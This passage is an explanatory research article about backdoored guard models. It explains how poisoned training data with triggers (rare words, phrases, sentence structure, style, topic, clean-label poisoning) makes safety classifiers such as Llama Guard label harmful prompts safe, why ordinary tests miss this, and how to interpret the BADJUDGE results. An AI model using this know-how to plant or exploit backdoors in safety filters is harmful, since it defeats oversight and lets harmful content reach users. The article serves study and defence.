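# Backdoored toxicity classifiers in AI guardrails: how poisoned training data makes harmful prompts pass as safe

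## What is a guard model, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

A guard model is a language model that labels text safe or unsafe so that the system around it can block unsafe text. Companies that build chatbots and other products on large language models (LLMs) run guard models alongside the main model, which answers the user. Researchers also call them guardrail classifiers or toxicity judges. They are one kind of LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies text.

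A guard model learns from labelled examples, and someone who corrupts those examples can plant a backdoor. The backdoored guard works normally on ordinary text, but it labels a harmful prompt safe whenever the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a small model from Meta's Llama Guard family, as part of a wider study of backdoors in LLM judges.

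### One prompt, two filters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a weapon past airport security. The system first sends the question to a guard model that acts as an input filter. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system returns a stock refusal and the main model never runs. Otherwise, the question goes to the main model, which may still refuse because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. The system then calls a guard model a second time, as an output filter, to check the main model's response in the context of the question. The user sees the response only if this verdict is "safe".

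Not every system has both filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, describes an open guard model that checks only prompts. According to the model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's current guard, an input filter stops unsafe content before the main model processes it. An output filter lets the main model try to answer a harmful question harmlessly, so the system censors less. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

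Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it, so a guard that needs the whole answer acts too late. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a version of the Qwen3Guard model that checks each token (a word or fragment of a word) as it appears. Another version has a third verdict, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe in a strict setting or as safe in a loose one.

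### From a language model to a guard model

Most guard models follow a recipe that Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta published in *Llama Guard* (2023). They started with a base model, the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), partly because a small model is cheaper to run. They wrote a policy that lists six categories of harm, including criminal planning and self-harm, and describes what counts as unsafe in each.

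Meta's researchers took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had an internal Llama model generate answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual work is to probe models for failures, labelled each prompt and each answer safe or unsafe and named the category. This produced 13,997 labelled prompt-and-answer pairs, a small dataset by later standards. Some categories had few examples, with only 89 prompts under self-harm.

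The last step was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The model was given the policy and a conversation, and learned to output "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the categories violated. The probability it assigns to that first word serves as a score. Inan and colleagues also took unsafe examples, deleted the violated category from the policy, and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge by the policy it was given. An operator can therefore change the policy, at least to a degree, without retraining the model.

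A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and hand a general-purpose model the policy in its prompt, with a request for a verdict. The formal definition in Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, makes the difference easy to state. A judge computes

R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the text under judgment, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps a few worked examples), θ is the model's weights and R is the verdict. Prompting changes C and leaves θ alone, while fine-tuning changes θ. A backdoor from poisoned training data sits in θ, where nobody can find it by rereading the policy. A general model that only gets a prompt has no safety-label dataset of its own for an attacker to corrupt, though it did learn from a great deal of other data.

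A guard can be either a specialised model or a general one. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests both kinds, including specialised guards such as Llama Guard 4 and general models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls somewhere in between. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), OpenAI trained it to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies and then label the content. It can therefore apply different policies, but it was still trained on a specialised dataset.

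### Who supplies the labels

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 18 guard models in their August 2026 benchmark paper, *TRACE*. The table gives their figures for the main current families. They did not test IBM's Granite Guardian, another widely cited family.

| Guard model | Developer | Base model | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | 12 billion | not given |
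| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 514,617 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 billion | 10,500 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral | 7 billion | 86,759 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 20 billion | not given |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 8 billion | 1.19 million |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 8 billion | 1.91 million |
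| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6 and 8 billion | 2.80 million |

The growth in the last column matters because a red team can label fourteen thousand examples by hand but is unlikely to label a million. Meta's Llama Guard models show this growth. The Llama Guard 3 card, as reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists the original English data plus "additional human and synthetically generated data". Llama Guard 4 reuses the Llama Guard 3 data and adds examples with several images, along with multilingual text that expert annotators wrote or that Meta had translated from English. NVIDIA's catalogue page, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, lists the labelling method only as "Human", which leaves unclear who labelled the data and whether the term also covers the data reused from Llama Guard 3.

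Alibaba's documentation describes machine labelling more openly. For Qwen3Guard, language models wrote many of the training prompts, and several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled data. The team used a small set of hand-labelled examples as its reference. On a human-annotated validation set, the voted labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 is high only when a labeller catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms). The team still found labelling errors, so it split the data in two and used models trained on each half to correct the labels in the other.

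Guard models also label data for other guard models. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for smaller classifiers, so the teacher's mistakes can end up in their training data.

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate reviewed 128 items from a guard dataset. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. This is decent evidence that the labels are mostly right, but weak evidence against a small amount of deliberate corruption. If 1% of a dataset were corrupt, a random sample of 128 items would contain no corrupt items about 28% of the time.

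### Poisoning, triggers and jailbreaks

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data on which a model trains, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted. The attacker might be a dishonest annotator, or someone who publishes text that a developer later collects. Poisoning can simply make a model worse across the board, which tends to show up in testing. A backdoor is more selective. Write f for the guard model that clean data would have produced, f̃ for the backdoored one, and A(x, t) for the prompt x with the trigger t added. In this notation, adapted from Tong and colleagues, the attacker wants two things:

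- f̃(x) = f(x) for ordinary prompts x
- f̃(A(x, t)) = "safe" for harmful prompts x

The trigger t can be a rare word, a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic. A style or sentence structure is harder for a human reader to notice than a rare word, because every word in the prompt may be ordinary.

When Llama Guard judges an answer, its input includes the user's question, so that input also contains any trigger in the question. If an operator uses the same guard model to filter both prompts and answers, the output filter may not be an independent check. Whether the backdoor also works when the model judges answers would depend on what the poisoned examples taught it.

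A jailbreak differs from a backdoor, though people often confuse the two, because it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. The Qwen report defines a jailbreak as content that "explicitly attempts to override the model's system prompt or model conditioning", and researchers use the word more loosely for any prompt built to get past a model's safety training or its filters. Wu and colleagues tested guard models on harmful requests disguised by simple encoding schemes. PolyGuard's larger model scored an F1 of 91% on the prompts in the benchmark as a whole and under 5% on the encoded ones. WildGuard fell from 86% to zero, so it caught none of the encoded prompts that the benchmark counted as unsafe. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had touched either model's training data; the training had just not prepared them for encoded prompts.

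Backdoors differ from jailbreaks in when the attacker acts and what each side knows. A jailbreaker has to search a finished model for a weakness, and a defender can run the same search. Someone who plants a backdoor acts before deployment and already knows the trigger, while the defender doesn't know what to look for or whether a backdoor exists. Tong and colleagues argue that backdoors are the more serious threat, partly because jailbreaks produce unnatural text that guardrails filter out. That distinction is weaker, because the encoding results show guards letting through encoded text, which is extremely unnatural.

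### Measuring a backdoor

Three rates describe how a guard model behaves under this kind of attack:

- attack success rate = triggered harmful prompts labelled safe ÷ all triggered harmful prompts
- clean accuracy = untriggered prompts labelled correctly ÷ all untriggered prompts
- false negative rate = harmful prompts labelled safe ÷ all harmful prompts

A false negative is a harmful input that the guard labels safe. A guard model's attack success rate is therefore its false negative rate on prompts that carry the trigger. The counts below are invented to show how the rates change. Each row has 500 test prompts, and the third row repeats the second row's prompts with the trigger added.

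| Test prompts (500 each) | Labelled safe by the clean guard | Labelled safe by the backdoored guard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, no trigger | 475 | 470 |
| Harmful, no trigger | 50 | 45 |
| Harmful, with trigger | 60 | 450 |

The clean guard correctly classifies 475 of 500 safe prompts and 450 of 500 harmful ones, for a clean accuracy of 92.5%. The backdoored guard gets 470 and 455 right, so its clean accuracy is also 92.5%. Its false negative rate on untriggered prompts is slightly lower, at 9% against 10%. An operator who tested both on untriggered prompts would have no reason to prefer the clean guard, even though the backdoored one has an attack success rate of 90%, against 12% for the clean one.

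So clean accuracy alone cannot reveal a backdoor. Neither can the attack success rate alone, because a guard that labelled every prompt safe would score 100%. That guard would be useless rather than backdoored, as its 50% clean accuracy on this test set would show. But if 95% of the test prompts were safe, the same guard would reach 95% clean accuracy, which is why reports should list the false negative rate separately.

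Papers do not always define clean accuracy the same way. Tong and colleagues define it in their appendix as agreement between the poisoned model and the clean one. In their main experiments, which test judges that score the quality of answers, they instead measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. A backdoored copy of a poor guard could score very well under the appendix definition, because it would only need to match the poor guard's outputs.

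The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because guard models miss some harmful text even without an attack. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of unsafe English answers from a main model and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, it misses an average of 57% of unsafe answers. Wu and colleagues found that PolyGuard's larger model missed 9.58% of harmful prompts, and that Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, Nemotron and gpt-oss-safeguard all miss unsafe content at a considerably higher rate than they block safe content. Some harmful prompts containing a trigger would therefore pass even a clean guard, and an odd word or unusual style might make a miss slightly more likely.

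The attack success rate after poisoning can overstate the effect of a backdoor, because the guard may have missed many of the same prompts before. For the Llama Guard model that Tong and colleagues poisoned, the rate rose from 45.03% to 82.87%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%. Poisoning therefore added about 38 points, reducing the share of triggered harmful prompts that the guard caught from 55% to 17%.

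## How does poisoned training data teach a classifier to call harmful text safe?

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the labels in its training data. The usual loss on a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose a model gives a prompt a 98% probability of being unsafe. The loss is about 0.02 if the recorded label is "unsafe", but about 4 if someone has changed the label to "safe". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss whether the label is true or false.

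Tong and colleagues write the objective of a poisoned training run as a sum of two averages. For a guard model it becomes

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + (1/M) Σ ℓ(f(x̃; θ), "safe")

The left-hand sum is over the N clean examples, each a prompt x with its correct label y. The right-hand sum is over the M poisoned examples, each a harmful prompt x̃ containing the trigger. Here ℓ is the loss on one example and θ is the model's weights.

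The developer never sees the split between clean and poisoned examples, and trains on all of them together as usual. If ρ is the poisoning rate, the average loss is (1 − ρ) × clean loss + ρ × poisoned loss. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the poisoned loss has only a hundredth of the weight, but training can still bring both losses close to zero. This is possible because the trigger hardly ever appears in the clean examples, so a model that learns "unsafe if harmful, except when the trigger is there" can fit both sets.

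### A classifier with two features

Take a toy classifier that sees only two things about a prompt: whether it is harmful (h = 1 or 0) and whether it contains the trigger (t = 1 or 0). It adds these up into a score, called a logit, and converts the logit into a probability:

s = −4 + 8h + wt

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Training on clean data leaves the trigger's weight w at zero, because the trigger carries no information. Suppose training on poisoned data moves w to −8.

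| Prompt | Logit, clean training | P(unsafe) | Logit, poisoned training | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no trigger | +4 | 0.98 | +4 | 0.98 |
| Harmful, with trigger | +4 | 0.98 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, no trigger | −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with trigger | −4 | 0.02 | −12 | below 0.0001 |

For every prompt without the trigger, t = 0 and the last term is zero, so the two classifiers give the same output. When the trigger is present, the poisoned classifier labels a harmful prompt safe as confidently as it does an ordinary harmless one.

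In a guard model, the logit corresponds to the gap between the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" as its next word. A real guard computes that gap from billions of weights, and a trigger doesn't necessarily shift it by a fixed amount. But the toy model does show how a backdoor can fail on a blatantly harmful prompt. If the prompt's logit is +10 without the trigger, it would still be +2 with it, which is an 88% probability of "unsafe".

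In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in a spam filter. Their simplest method got 97% of triggered spam through but cut the filter's F1 score on clean email from 99 to 41. Their best method kept the filter working but got just under 60% through. They suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it contains strong signals, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. If guard models behave the same way, a trigger would work least well on the most blatantly harmful requests.

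### Why the trigger becomes a shortcut

Training reaches a weight like −8 through many small steps. In a logistic classifier, each example changes each weight in proportion to

(label − P(unsafe)) × feature

where the label is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Early in training on poisoned data, a triggered harmful prompt has P(unsafe) = 0.98 and the label 0. It therefore pushes down on both the weight for harmful content and the weight for the trigger, with a force of 0.98. A correctly labelled harmful prompt without the trigger pushes the harmful-content weight up, with a force of only 0.02, because the model already gets it right.

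At the start of training, a single poisoned example therefore affects the weights about 55 times as strongly as a clean one. But if the harmful-content weight drops, the model becomes less sure about all the untriggered harmful prompts, and they push the weight up more strongly until it recovers. The trigger appears only in examples labeled "safe", so no example raises its weight, which keeps falling until the model classifies the poisoned examples as safe.

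The attacker needs harmful examples without the trigger to keep their correct label. Otherwise, the model could fit the poisoned data by labeling everything safe, and the first routine test would expose it. Kurita and colleagues kept some clean toxic examples in their poisoned data to avoid a "pathological model that only predicts the target class". Tong and colleagues point out that when the attacker changes only labels that were not already the desired one, the trigger is the only feature that accounts for the change. Adding the trigger to a harmless prompt would teach the model much less, because the model already classifies that prompt as safe.

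*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a paper on defences, still uses the same design for its test attacks, adding triggers to samples from outside the target class and relabelling them.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* that a backdoor is a deliberate version of a familiar failure in machine learning, in which models learn shortcuts from their training data. In one well-known case, models trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the text contained words such as "nobody" or "never", because those words happened to go with that label in the training data.

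He and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with a z-score:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of training examples that contain a word, p̂ is the share of those examples with a given label, and p is the share expected if the word had nothing to do with the label. If half of a dataset is labelled safe, a word that appears in 100 examples has a z-score of 1 when 55 of them are labelled safe and 10 when all of them are. In the datasets that He and colleagues poisoned, including one of offensive language, the inserted trigger words had z-scores far outside the range of ordinary words. However, they had poisoned a fifth of the training data. For a given share of safe labels, z is proportional to the square root of n, so a trigger in fewer examples would have a less extreme z-score.

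*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural trojans" found in models that nobody had attacked. A model may learn, for instance, to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

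Suppose the trigger is a rare word that occurs in one of every 100,000 natural prompts. A test set of 2,000 natural prompts should then contain

2,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.02

triggered prompts. There is about a 2% chance that even one turns up. If it does, it will probably be harmless, in which case "safe" is the right answer and the test records no error. For a 95% chance of including a single triggered prompt, harmful or not, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts.

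A more common trigger would appear more often in testing but might still go unnoticed. If a topic occurs in one of every 500 prompts, a test of 2,000 prompts should contain four on that topic. Even if all four were harmful and the guard labeled them all safe, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, which most developers would attribute to chance.

Test results can be misleading when a developer sets aside part of the training dataset for testing, as is common, because the test examples may be poisoned too. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 2,000 randomly chosen examples would include about 20 poisoned ones, each falsely labeled "safe". The backdoored model would classify these as safe, and the test would count its answers as correct. A model trained on clean data would classify most of them as unsafe and be marked wrong each time. The backdoored model could therefore score almost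 a percentage point higher.

### Kinds of trigger

Researchers mostly study five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What the attacker does | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Inserts a word or meaningless token that people hardly ever type | It looks out of place |
| Fixed phrase | Inserts the same short sentence each time | It repeats word for word |
| Sentence structure | Rewords the prompt to fit an unusual grammatical pattern | The wording can be stilted |
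| Style | Rewrites the prompt in, say, biblical or poetic language | The style differs from the rest of the data |
| Topic | Mentions a particular subject or name | Innocent users set it off too |

An inserted word or phrase gives the model the clearest signal because it is identical every time, but it is also easy for people to see. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) tested how noticeable different triggers are by mixing 40 altered film-review sentences with 160 normal ones and asking annotators which ones a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score was 87 when the trigger was a fixed phrase, 73 when it was rare words and 10 when it was a sentence structure. Some of the reworded sentences in the paper are garbled, so annotators may have missed them partly because real film reviews can be clumsy too.

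Some attacks reduce this trade-off. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes triggers that replace letters with look-alike characters, so the text looks normal to a reader but gives the model different input. It also describes using a language model to write a new trigger sentence to suit each input, which avoids repeating a fixed phrase.

Rarity matters for triggers based on sentence structure as well as for trigger words. Qi and colleagues tried six grammatical patterns as triggers on a film-review classifier. The attack succeeded 88.9% of the time with a pattern that already occurred in 32% of the training sentences, and 96.9% of the time with one that occurred in 0.01% of them. Clean accuracy was also higher with the rarer pattern, at 90.4% compared with 86.6%. This fits the toy classifier, where correctly labelled examples that contain the pattern counteract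 the weight it gains from poisoned ones.

Style works as a trigger because it is irrelevant to most classification tasks, as researchers cited in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) observed. An attacker can rewrite a threat in verse, for example, without changing its meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that an earlier attack of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a very distinctive style, such as that of the Bible, may be more effective but is also easier to spot as an outlier, and suggests that attackers can look for a "sweet spot" between effectiveness and stealth. Newer work, such as *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), continues to study style triggers.

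Topics are the least studied of the five. In the nearest early experiment, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers in a sentiment classifier. Adding the names made the classifier label every negative review they tested as positive, while its accuracy on clean data stayed at 92%. But people often mention companies, and Kurita and colleagues warn that a common trigger will go off on unrelated text, which makes the attack easier to detect, and that later training on clean data is likely to overwrite the backdoor.

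### Poison with correct labels

A false label stays visible even when the trigger is hidden. The annotators in the film-review test saw sentences without labels and only had to say whether a machine had altered them. Someone reviewing a guard dataset would see the labels too, and would notice a request for help with a weapon marked "safe", however natural the wording.

A clean-label attack poisons the training data without changing any labels. The attacker adds a trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. For a guard model, these are harmless prompts correctly labeled "safe". A reviewer could check every one of them and find nothing wrong, but the model could still learn to associate the trigger with "safe" because the trigger appears only in examples with that label.

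This also suits an attacker who can only publish text for developers to collect. Tong and colleagues point out that such an attacker may be able to predict the label.

Clean-label poisoning is usually weaker than poisoning with changed labels, probably because the model can classify a harmless prompt correctly without using the trigger. In the toy classifier, a harmless prompt with a correct label already has P(unsafe) = 0.02, so it pushes on the trigger's weight with a force of 0.02, compared with 0.98 for a relabelled harmful prompt. Clean-label poisoning was also far less effective in Tong and colleagues' experiments on judges that score the quality of answers. Researchers are still trying to strengthen it without making the trigger conspicuous, for instance with the style attributes studied in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025).

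### From toxicity detectors to language-model judges

Backdoor research began with images in 2017. According to Qi and colleagues, the first study devoted to text came in 2019, when Dai and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence into film reviews. Within two years, detectors of toxic and offensive language became standard test cases because the motive for attacking them was obvious.

Kurita and colleagues chose "non-toxic" as their target label to simulate someone trying to get past a filter. Their attacker trains a backdoor into a general-purpose language model and publishes its weights. The victim downloads them and fine-tunes the model on clean data that the attacker hasn't touched. The researchers tested whether the backdoor survived this fine-tuning. Adding the trigger words to toxic posts got 7.3% of them past a detector without a backdoor. When the attacker knew the victim's dataset,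 between 99% and 100% got past the backdoored detectors, depending on the method, while the F1 score on clean posts fell from 80.2 to between 78.3 and 79.3. When the attacker had only a similar public dataset, between 74% and 100% got past.

Qi and colleagues poisoned the training data directly, using a dataset of about 12,000 posts labelled offensive or not offensive. They attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. When they reworded offensive posts to use the trigger, a rare sentence structure, 99.2% passed as inoffensive. Accuracy on clean data fell from 82.9% to 82.5%. The attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time after they fine-tuned a backdoored model again on clean data. However, they had corrupted 20% of the training data, or 30% in the version with extra fine-tuning, which would be a lot for a developer to miss. They also do not report how many of the reworded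 posts a clean model would have missed, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the backdoor.

Language-model judges gave attackers more places to put a trigger than the toxicity detectors of 2020, which read a post and chose between two labels. A judge may read a question, an answer and a set of criteria, and Tong and colleagues found that a trigger in any of these could manipulate a judge that rates quality.

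Larger models can also recognise subtler features. Reese and colleagues warn that abstract concepts or the context of a conversation can act as triggers in large language models, and that the range of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods unworkable. Qi and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that more powerful models might be easier to backdoor because they are better at learning every kind of feature. Their evidence was thin. They compared three classifiers on film reviews, and the results did not quite fit the suggestion. A BERT model with extra clean fine-tuning recognised the trigger structure better than an older type of network (93% accuracy against 78%), but the attack succeeded slightly less often on it (91.5% against 93.1%).

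Llama Guard learned from honest data that the same harmful text can deserve a different verdict depending on the rest of the input, because Inan and colleagues relabelled some training examples after deleting a category from the policy. A backdoor works similarly, except that the verdict depends on a trigger rather than a missing category. Training on such relabelled examples could plausibly make a guard quicker to learn a planted exception, but testing this would require comparing guards trained with and without them.

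## What happened when researchers poisoned a Llama Guard model?

Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of a Llama Guard model's training data. This raised the share of harmful prompts labelled safe from 45.03% to 82.87%, while clean accuracy barely changed, going from 92.72% to 92.74%. They report the experiment in one small table and two sentences, so the figures take some work to interpret.

### A case study in a paper about grading

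The paper is mainly about judges that grade the quality of answers. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots, so a dishonest developer could gain from a judge that favours its own product. In the main experiment, the attacker controls both the chatbot and the judge. Tong and colleagues trained a chatbot to include the trigger in every answer, and trained a judge on data in which answers containing the trigger got top marks. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, scored answers from 1 to 5. Under the strongest attack, the chatbot's average score on 80 test questions rose from 1.5 to 4.9.

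The researchers describe this experiment in detail, with several triggers, levels of attacker access, poisoning rates, detectors and repairs. The guard experiment is one of three short case studies near the end. In another, they attacked a reranker, a model that sorts documents by how well they match a search query. They name the reranker and the dataset, and report a test on 6,980 queries. The poisoned document came first for 96.9% of queries, compared with 0.7% in the clean condition, so the attack accounts for almost all of the final figure. For the guard model, they give no dataset or test size, and the rate was already 45% before the attack.

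### Five versions of one figure

Tong and colleagues give the guard's final error rate as 89% in the abstract, "over 82.9%" in the introduction, 83.9% in the case study's text, 82.87% in the accompanying table and 83% in the conclusion. The table's figure rounds to 82.9% or 83%, and 83.9% is probably a typo for 82.9%. The 89% is harder to explain, but it could be a typo or a result from an earlier run.

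Tong and colleagues still have 89% in the abstract on the conference's website, and they have not revised their preprint, dated 1 March 2025. On their conference poster, they use 82.87%. Other figures in the paper also vary. The success rate for a quality judge with 1% poisoned data is 76.3% in one place and 81.2% in another.

The table's figure is the safest to quote because it is the most precise and comes with a baseline. According to the table, the attack added 37.84 points to a miss rate that was already high. Someone who read only the abstract could easily assume that the guard caught nearly everything before the attack and missed 89% afterward.

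### How could the guard miss 45% and still be 93% accurate?

Suppose that both measures came from the same prompts, and that 45.03% is the share of harmful prompts that the clean guard missed. Let h be the share of the test prompts that were harmful. The misses then make up 0.4503 × h of the whole test set. The guard was wrong on 7.28% of the test set in total, so

0.4503 × h ≤ 0.0728

h ≤ 0.162

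At most about 16% of the prompts can have been harmful, and the share reaches 16% only if the guard never flagged a harmless prompt. A test set taken from ordinary chatbot traffic might contain so few harmful prompts, since most users ask for nothing harmful. If the test set was more balanced, there must be another explanation.

Tong and colleagues may have used two test sets, since they define the attack success rate on a poisoned test set and clean accuracy on a clean one in an appendix. If the harmful prompts came from a harder set, the guard could have missed 45% of them and still done well on the clean set. That miss rate would not be shocking for a model with a billion parameters, since Meta reports that Llama Guard 4, which is twelve times the size, misses 31% of unsafe English answers.

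The attack success rate may instead cover all prompts, including harmless ones. In the main experiments, Tong and colleagues define it as the share of all test answers that receive the top score, whether or not they deserve it. They warn that it can be above zero without any attack. The equivalent for a guard would be the share of all prompts labelled safe, which would be about 45% for a good guard on a balanced test set.

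This would make the effect much larger than 38 points. If 500 of 1,000 prompts were harmful, the clean guard would have to label about 439 of the harmless prompts and about 12 of the harmful ones safe to match the published figures. After poisoning, it would label 829 prompts safe. Even if that included all 500 harmless prompts, the other 329 would be harmful. The miss rate on harmful prompts would then have risen from about 2% to at least 66%.

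However, Tong and colleagues describe the 82.87% on the poster as toxic prompts classified as non-toxic, and they use similar wording throughout the paper. That suggests they counted only harmful prompts.

The 16% limit also depends on how clean accuracy is defined. The appendix defines it as agreement with the clean model, but the guard table must use a different definition, because it lists 92.72% before poisoning and a clean model agrees with itself 100% of the time. Tong and colleagues may have compared the guard's verdicts with the correct labels, or with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, as they did for the quality judges. If they used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the 16% limit would not apply, because the two models could agree on a harmful prompt that both had missed.

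A third possibility is that the trigger text itself misled the clean guard. For the quality judges, Tong and colleagues write in the main text that the answers contained the trigger in both the "before" and "after" tests, and that only the judge changed. But in the results caption, they write that "before" means neither the judge nor the chatbot was poisoned, which would mean the answers didn't contain the trigger. They don't explain which description applies to the guard.

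If the "before" prompts did contain the trigger, its wording may account for some of the 45%. A rare word probably wouldn't have that large an effect. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, trigger words got only 7.3% of toxic posts past a detector without a backdoor. Rewriting a prompt in a different style or sentence structure could matter more, because it can garble the meaning. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, software rewrites an answer about two teachers with opposing methods, and the new version no longer shows how the methods differ. A harmful request rewritten this way might no longer be clearly harmful. If the "before" prompts did not contain the trigger, the 38-point rise combines the effect of the backdoor with any effect of the wording.

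### Working back from the decimals

The smallest number of prompts that can produce both published percentages, 45.03% and 82.87%, after rounding to two decimal places is 362. With that number, the guard would have labelled 163 prompts safe before poisoning and 300 after. Clean accuracy must come from a larger set. If each accuracy figure comes from a single run, a change of 0.02 points requires more than 3,300 prompts, because one prompt in a smaller set would shift the result by more than that, even allowing for rounding.

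These counts fit ToxicChat, a public dataset of prompts that people typed into a chatbot. Its test set has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them labelled toxic. Classifying 4,713 of the 5,083 prompts correctly gives an accuracy of 92.72%, and classifying 4,714 correctly gives 92.74%. This is a guess, because Tong and colleagues do not name ToxicChat and many larger counts would produce the same percentages. The dataset could be checked in their released code if it includes an evaluation script for the guard experiment.

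If the guess is right, both measures came from the same test set, and the guard could miss 45% of harmful prompts and still be 93% accurate because nearly all the prompts were harmless. The clean accuracy would then mean very little, because a guard that labelled all 5,083 prompts safe would be wrong on only the 362 harmful ones. It would score 92.9%, slightly better than the real guard did before or after poisoning.

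The guard might also have become more lenient in general, without a backdoor. At 92.74% accuracy, the poisoned guard made 369 errors on the 5,083 prompts without the trigger. Suppose it missed 300 harmful prompts and flagged 69 harmless ones. It would then miss harmful prompts just as often without the trigger as with it, and the published table would be the same. This explanation is consistent with the table if fewer than about 8.8% of the prompts in the shared test set are harmful.

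I would not bet on that explanation, but the evidence against it comes from other experiments.

In Tong and colleagues' main experiment with a rare-word trigger, the poisoned judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers went from 42.5% to 45%. The judge was clearly responding to the trigger, because GPT-4o-mini's average score was only 1.6 out of 5 and the two would have stopped agreeing if the judge had given everything top marks. The older toxicity detectors also kept most of their accuracy on clean posts after poisoning. A guard model trained in the same way would probably learn the trigger too.

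### What the guard experiment leaves out

Tong and colleagues call the model "Llama-3.1-1B-Guard", a name that matches no known release. The closest match is Llama Guard 3-1B, which Meta built from Llama 3.2, according to its model card, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. The "3.1" may come from the larger Llama Guard 3 family, which Meta designed to support Llama 3.1, according to Ollama's model catalogue page, *Llama Guard 3*.

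It is also unclear whether Tong and colleagues trained Meta's finished guard further on poisoned data or trained a guard from a general-purpose base model. If they started with Meta's guard, the "before" figures could be for that guard as released, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the poison with the effect of extra training on a new dataset. A fair comparison needs a second guard that had the same extra training, but on clean data.

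The researchers do not identify the guard's training data or the trigger, or say how much control over the data they assumed the attacker had. The paper's table of training settings covers only the quality judges and the chatbots. They averaged the main results over three training runs, but do not mention repeat runs for the guard.

Tong and colleagues tested the guard at only one poisoning rate, 10%, and report one set of results. They don't report comparing triggers on the guard or testing whether the backdoor also works when the guard checks a chatbot's answers. They tried their detectors and repairs only on the quality judges, so the success of model merging there doesn't show that it would repair a guard model.

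Even so, the rise from 45% to 83% is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. If poisoning had no effect, a test with only 100 harmful prompts would rarely show a gap of more than about 14 points. Under any of the readings above, the poisoned guard let through many more harmful prompts containing the trigger, and this did not show in its overall accuracy.

The most useful missing figure is the poisoned guard's miss rate on harmful prompts without the trigger. If the attack success rate covers only harmful prompts, a miss rate near 45% would point to a backdoor, while one near 83% would mean that the poison had made the guard worse at detecting harmful prompts, with or without the trigger.

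## Does the effect hold for other models, triggers and amounts of poison?

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a poisoned classifier misses harmful prompts that don't contain the trigger, which Tong and colleagues didn't measure in the Llama Guard experiment. With the strongest backdoor, five of the six models tested labelled at least 70% of triggered harmful prompts safe but missed no more than 14% of untriggered ones. One of the five treated almost any random token as the trigger. The sixth model barely learned the backdoor.

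### Chat models turned into classifiers

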